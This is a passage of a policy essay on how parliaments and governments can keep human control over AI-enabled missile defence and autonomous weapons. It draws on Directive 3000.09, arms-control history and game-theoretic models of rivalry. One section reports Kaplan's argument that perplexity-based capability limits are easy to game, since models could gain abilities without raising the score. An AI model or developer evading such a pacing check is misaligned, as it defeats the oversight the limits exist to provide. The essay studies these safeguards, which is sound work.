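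Congress has also succeeded by controlling money. In the summer of 1973 it banned spending on combat in Indochina after 15 August, and the bombing of Cambodia stopped on that date. Nixon had vetoed an earlier cut-off and accepted this one as a compromise, so Congress had to wait six weeks for it to take effect. A proposal in Just Security would add the same kind of cut-off to the War Powers Resolution, along with a shorter deadline and a definition of hostilities. Parliament could similarly withhold the money for the crews' redundancy payments until the ministry had completed every step.

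Presidents have usually filed the required reports, even while evading the limits that went with them. The reports on the first boat strikes and on the war with Iran did not stop either campaign, but they committed the administration to an account that critics could compare with its later one. Written reasons seem worth requiring for this purpose, provided that a waiver without them has no legal effect. Otherwise a minister can send a letter like the one Anthropic received and promise the details later.

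Automatic review has the worst record, because American emergencies continue when Congress skips a review. Under a much stricter rule in South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a majority of all members, and later ones need 60%. But when COVID-19 arrived in 2020, the government used an ordinary law to declare a "state of disaster" instead of a state of emergency, and a minister kept extending it for two years without a vote in parliament.

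A strict procedure can thus lead officials to use a weaker one, as the directive of 12 June also suggests. To prevent this, parliament could apply the missile-defence rules to any order that lets the AI system fire without human approval, whichever law the minister cites. The rules should describe the act they cover in physical terms, such as an interceptor leaving its launcher without a crew member pressing a button, so that ministers have less to reinterpret.

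There is little evidence for narrow waivers except the failure of broad ones. Suppose that letting the system fire early under a waiver saves 40 lives on average in a real attack, and loses 10 on average when the minister wrongly believes an attack is coming. The waiver saves lives overall as long as there are fewer than four false alarms for each real attack. A waiver that any minister can use alone might easily exceed that limit, while one that needs the approval of five sixths of parliament probably would not.

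Requiring the larger majority also creates a risk that too few members will be available to vote in an emergency. The 60 days in the Iran war ran out while Congress was in recess, and a missile attack could begin at night during the summer holidays. Parliament could let its members vote remotely and rehearse an emergency vote once a year without telling them the date. An approved waiver would last 14 days, and each extension would need a new vote. If the ministry could not reach enough members in time, the crews would keep control.

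## Do such procedures survive rivalry between states?

A parliament can close most of the loopholes in its own rules, but it cannot bind a neighbouring state. Suppose the missile-defence ministry spends nine months testing its AI system while a hostile neighbour installs one at once. The neighbour might then be able to stop the ministry's missiles while its own still reached their targets, and could threaten an attack with much less fear of retaliation. Members of parliament who voted for the waiting period when tensions were low may abandon it when they learn that the neighbour has installed its system.

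### What waiting costs when a rival may not wait

In the two-period example, deploying the AI system irrevocably at once is worth 4. Waiting is worth 8 if the ministry is certain to learn whether the system is sound. If letting the neighbour get ahead carries an expected loss of *c*, waiting is worth 8 − *c* and is better than deploying at once only when *c* is below 4. If the ministry has only a probability *q* of learning whether the system is sound, *c* must be below 6*q* − 2.

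The size of *c* depends on whether the neighbour deploys. Suppose the ministry loses 10 if it waits while the neighbour deploys, and nothing otherwise.

| | Neighbour waits | Neighbour deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry waits and learns | 8 | −2 |
| Ministry commits at once | 4 | 4 |

The ministry should wait if it thinks the neighbour is less than 40% likely to deploy, and commit if it thinks the chance is higher. A neighbour in the same position will reason the same way, so both may rush only because each expects the other to. Both would gain from a pause, and neither would gain by breaking it.

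A pause is much harder to keep if being the only country with the system is itself an advantage. If that advantage is worth more than 4, the ministry would do better to commit even if it knew the neighbour would wait, so the neighbour has no reason to trust its promise to wait.

Verification helps in both cases. Suppose there is an even chance that the neighbour deploys, which makes *c* equal to 5 and waiting a mistake. Now suppose inspectors or satellites would spot the preparations with probability *d*, early enough for the ministry to end its wait and cut its loss from 10 to 2. The expected loss becomes

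*c* = 0.5 × (10 − 8*d*),

which is below 4 once *d* is above 25%. Inspection can therefore be far from perfect and still make waiting worthwhile, as long as the ministry keeps its own system ready to deploy. A neighbour that expects the ministry to catch it also has less to gain by cheating.

A shared pause can lower *c* even without inspectors. If an agreement cut the neighbour's chance of deploying from 50% to 20%, *c* would fall from 5 to 2. But the ministry would have to guess these numbers, and its generals and diplomats would probably guess differently.

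A reversible deployment still avoids most of this disadvantage, so rivalry is a poor reason to disband the crews. However, the neighbour may respond to the new system regardless of how many crews the state keeps.

### The nuclear test moratorium

In 1949 Fermi and Rabi hoped that countries would pledge not to build the hydrogen bomb and would detect anyone who tested one. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain paused all nuclear tests in early November 1958, just after talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva, and none of them tested another bomb for 34 months.

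No inspectors monitored the pause, because the three governments were still arguing about inspection. That summer, experts from both sides had agreed that roughly 170 land stations and ten ships could detect most explosions stronger than 5,000 tons of TNT. American underground tests in October showed that the stations would mistake many more earthquakes for bombs than the experts had assumed. In 1959 the physicist Albert Latter calculated that a country could weaken the signal from a blast by a factor of up to 300 by setting it off in a huge cavern. By 1961 the Americans and British wanted at least 12 visits a year to suspicious sites, but the Soviet government, which suspected them of wanting to spy, offered three.

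President Eisenhower declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume nuclear testing, though he promised to give notice first. Khrushchev said the Soviet Union would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had never joined the pause, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that nuclear tests would resume in the autumn. He announced the decision on 30 August, during a crisis over Berlin, and the first bomb went off two days later. By early November the Soviet Union had exploded more than 50, including the largest in history. The United States tested a bomb underground within about two weeks, but it had no series of atmospheric tests ready and did not begin one until April 1962.

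The Soviet Union could prepare for these tests without breaking the moratorium, which covered only explosions. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that Americans now knew "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He had good reason to be angry, but the pause had set his country back fairly little, because the United States still had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. *c* stayed low even though American leaders had overestimated their rival's patience and had almost no way of seeing the preparations.

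In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions from outside their borders. The treaty still allowed underground tests. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on condition that the country kept its laboratories strong, went on testing underground and stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests. This readiness meant the Soviet Union would gain less from a surprise return to testing. But the arms race continued, and the United States tested more bombs after the treaty than before it.

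### Nixon's biological weapons review

President Nixon went further in 1969 and gave up all germ weapons without waiting for a rival to agree. The United States had been making them since the 1940s. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review of the programme in April, partly because Congress and the public were increasingly hostile to it. On 28 May Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ordered the departments to assess the threat, the usefulness of the weapons and the policy options.

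The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep biological weapons. Others argued that the weapons were slow and unpredictable, that the United States could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons, and that American research would show poorer countries how to build a cheap means of mass killing. The National Security Council met on 18 November. A week later Nixon renounced biological warfare, limited research to defence and ordered officials to plan the destruction of the stocks.

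Nixon's announcement did not settle the status of toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. Officials disagreed about whether toxins counted as biological or chemical weapons, so Nixon ordered a second review and renounced them too in February 1970.

The decision held in the United States, with one known lapse. The army destroyed its stocks, but in 1975 the CIA admitted that it still had about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, which officers had kept despite the president's order.

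The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then greatly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspection system. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

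American restraint does not seem to have reassured the Soviet Union. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were still making germ weapons in secret until he visited their old sites in 1991. Inviting Soviet visitors to those sites 20 years earlier might have weakened the case for the Soviet programme. But some Soviet biologists also wanted the programme because they expected genetic engineering to make new weapons possible.

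Nixon's review succeeded as a decision procedure even though his rival cheated for two decades, because the United States did not need germ weapons to deter a germ attack. A government considering an AI system should therefore ask whether it has another way to answer a rival that builds one. A country with nuclear submarines can keep human crews on its missile defences even if a rival automates its own, because the rival still has to fear retaliation. The comparison with germ weapons fails if an AI lead would let the rival disable the submarines too. Detecting a rival's AI weapons would also be more like detecting germ weapons than nuclear ones, because a data centre that trains weapons software looks much like one that trains chatbots.

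### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The United States has had a decision procedure for autonomous weapons since November 2012, when Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter signed Directive 3000.09. Kathleen Hicks, deputy secretary under President Biden, approved a new version in January 2023. According to Breaking Defense, it grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group. Michael Horowitz, who led the update, told Breaking Defense (2023) and other reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and stressed that it prohibited no particular weapon.

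The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in weapon systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A weapon still counts as autonomous if a supervisor can override it. If an operator has to choose the targets, the weapon is semi-autonomous. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons or mines.

An autonomous weapon needs the approval of three senior officials at each of two stages, unless it qualifies for an exemption.

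| Stage | Who must approve | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design leaves room for human judgment and keeps attacks within the time and area the commander intends. Engineers have planned realistic tests, and lawyers have done a first review. |
| Before troops get it for operations | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman | Tests have covered realistic conditions and enemy countermeasures. Operators can understand the weapon and switch it off, and engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. Lawyers have finished their review. |

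A modified weapon must pass both stages again if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. This rule suits software that changes every few months, because a minor update does not restart the process.

The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, some non-lethal ones, and supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones by attacking objects rather than people. For bases and crewed vehicles, the attack must also be too fast or too large for people to handle alone. The three officials might therefore never review the missile-defence ministry's system, as long as a supervisor could stop the system. That depends partly on whether a city counts as an "installation", which the directive does not define. Officials would have to record why the exemption applied. But disbanding the crews would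 not start a review, because every trigger concerns the weapon itself.

Any of the officials involved may ask the deputy secretary to waive the senior review if there is an "urgent military need". The directive sets no time limit on a waiver. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* added a duty to tell the defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, including the reasons for it and how long it should last. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the secretary already had to notify the committees of changes to the directive within 30 days and report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

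Under these duties, Congress learns what has happened but has no veto. If the Pentagon had issued a waiver on the first day of the war with Iran, it could have waited until 30 March, eight days before the ceasefire, to report it.

The procedure has a good default, because a weapon that needs approval cannot go ahead without it. But it sets no minimum waiting time, and the working group advising the three officials consists entirely of government employees and serving officers. Nobody is assigned to argue against a weapon. The standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is also loose, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it does not require an operator to control the weapon by hand.

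Little is known about how the Pentagon has used the procedure. In March 2019, more than six years after Carter signed the directive, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, according to DefenseScoop (2023). Manufacturers may have avoided designs that would need approval, which would mean the rule was working, or the exemptions may have covered everything the armed forces wanted. The annual reports to Congress should help the committees tell which explanation is right, but DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the department as largely unforthcoming in public.

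### Ninety days to rewrite it

In the memorandum of 5 June 2026 on faster military use of AI, Trump complained that America's competitors were deploying autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required him to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

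A yearly review is a reasonable way to keep a safeguard current, especially since the old text stays in force until it is replaced, but the department that would carry out the review also wants to adopt AI faster. Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and former marine, asked Hegseth a week later whether 90 days left enough time to analyse the dangers. He worried about weapons that hit American or allied troops by mistake. An ally that suffered such an accident might close its bases or airspace to American forces, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily built weapon into causing one.

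Gallego's point complicates the argument that rivalry favours speed, because a faulty weapon can give a rival an opportunity. Haste can therefore weaken a state's strategic position as well as harm people.

Other officials were less worried. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Horowitz said he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons, though he thought Congress should write the human role into law. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said that any policy would be out of date in six months and that its writers had to consider what adversaries were doing. A defence official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator had always been "in the loop", but this seems inconsistent with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, which can choose its targets without a human operator.

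The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article from that week, called for designers to build human control into the weapons instead of relying on better definitions. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version of the directive by early December. It may have missed the deadline, or finished a text and kept it private. The law requires it to tell the defence committees about any change, but the committees do not have to tell anyone else.

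Meanwhile the department has been building the organisation that would use these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command's planners want it operating by 1 October 2027 and intend to send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but the planners wrote on 30 November that without legislation Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He may be entitled to do so, but Congress would then have less influence over the command's powers.

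### The 2027 defence bill

Congress could protect the review from a presidential order by putting it into a statute. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would do this, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Democrats wrote most of the language on autonomous weapons, and the Republican majority accepted it. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so its sponsors evidently think a country can compete and still review its weapons.

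The draft partly defines "appropriate" judgment. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the system must record how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These records could make future reviews much better informed. A weapon that rarely hits the wrong target may go years without an accident, but near misses could reveal the same fault sooner. For this to work, officers would have to trust that reporting a near miss would not end their careers.

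The committee would also forbid any use of AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This ban should be easy to keep even if Russia or China does not follow, because American submarines could still retaliate after a first strike without AI making the decision to fire. But the ban would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to prohibit. It also would not prevent an AI system from giving a president a false warning that leaves six minutes to respond.

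The House committee focused instead on software that recommends targets or plans attacks. Its draft would make the Pentagon write rules for such software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Directive 3000.09 mainly covers weapons, so a program that proposes 1,000 targets a day can escape the senior review because people approve the list. Bill Bender, a retired general, supports oversight of these programs but expects Congress to struggle to loosen the limits promptly as the technology improves.

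All of these reviews depend on people who can test weapons. The Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's office for operational testing, which Hegseth had already cut back in 2025. This year's budget request would reduce its funding by two thirds. If the cost of a test stayed the same, the office could test only a third as many systems. The rest would have to wait, which would push commanders to ask for waivers, or the three officials would have to rely on the manufacturers' own results. Congress can reject the cut, and codifying the review would achieve much less if it didn't.

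Neither chamber's version of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill was law by mid-November. The House Armed Services Committee finished its bill on 4 June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). By 15 October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). A week later, the Center for American Progress was still asking legislators to include strong safeguards, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The two chambers have to agree on a single text, and in November some senators also hoped to use the bill to renew Section 702.

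### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China could make each other's procedures easier to keep by promising to follow similar ones. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi discussed AI more broadly in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. In its account of the talks, China said AI should remain "always under human control".

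Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

If both presidents meant what they said, the chance that either country hands its weapons over to AI may have fallen a little. But an unwritten promise with no inspectors is even weaker than the test moratorium, when seismographs could at least detect a large explosion. Nobody outside a command post can tell when a general stops checking his computer's recommendations. "Involved" is also as vague as "appropriate", since an officer who switches on a weapon in the morning could be called involved in everything it attacks that afternoon.

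In September the two governments had announced a more practical step, a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. If a Chinese drone fired on an American ship because of a software fault, Beijing could use the channel to explain before Washington retaliated. Washington would have to believe the explanation, and a government that had attacked on purpose would offer the same excuse. Sharing the weapon's records of how it selected its target would make the explanation more credible. American law may soon require the armed forces to keep such records anyway.

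### The laboratories' pacing proposals

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested slowing the race by having laboratories agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits would rise over time, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The proposal resembles a decision procedure with a capability trigger and a default of stopping.

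Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the metric. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. An inspector could calculate the score in an afternoon.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's scores four days later and offered to collaborate. But he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He added that laboratories would turn to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks, because it can add abilities without improving the score. If he is right, a model could stay under the limit and still become much better at planning an attack. Kaplan also wrote that public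 estimates of the computing power behind Anthropic's models have typically been too high, which suggests that outsiders cannot check a laboratory's pace without its help.

Even with a better measure, the agreement would bind companies rather than armies. A defence ministry could keep adapting the models it already had, and developers in China would have little reason to hold back unless they joined. The proposals could still lower *c* in one respect, because if no laboratory can release a far more capable model without warning, a government that spends six months on a review runs less risk that its rival will buy a much better model in the meantime. Governments would probably have to write the limits into law, because a company that is losing customers has good reason to leave a voluntary agreement.

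### A pause the neighbour can check

The missile-defence ministry and its neighbour could agree to keep human crews in charge of their batteries for three years. Because inspectors could not verify a promise about software, each launcher's firing circuit would run through a key switch that a crew member had to turn. Visiting engineers could check this by tracing the wires, without seeing any code.

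A cheating government would have to rewire its launchers. If the work took six weeks and inspectors came at random times, once a month on average, they would have about a 75% chance of arriving during it. If they recognised the rewiring, the ministry's expected loss from waiting would fall from 5 to 2, even if it still thought there was a 50% chance that the neighbour would cheat.

The ministry would keep its own AI system installed and tested during the pause, as the Joint Chiefs kept their laboratories ready in 1963. The ministry could then respond within days if the inspectors raised the alarm. The neighbour would see this readiness and might fear a surprise, so it should have the same right to send inspectors.

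Parliament would also need to decide who may declare that the neighbour has cheated. The minister and her generals want the system and are the most likely to read an ambiguous photograph as proof. The parliamentary committee could examine the evidence with an intelligence officer assigned to find innocent explanations, and decide within 48 hours. If it confirmed the breach, the ministry could let the system fire without human approval, subject to the limits on any emergency waiver, but the crews would stay in place.

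If the neighbour refused all inspections, the ministry could still install the system and keep the crews, but it would pay for both every year for as long as the rivalry lasted.
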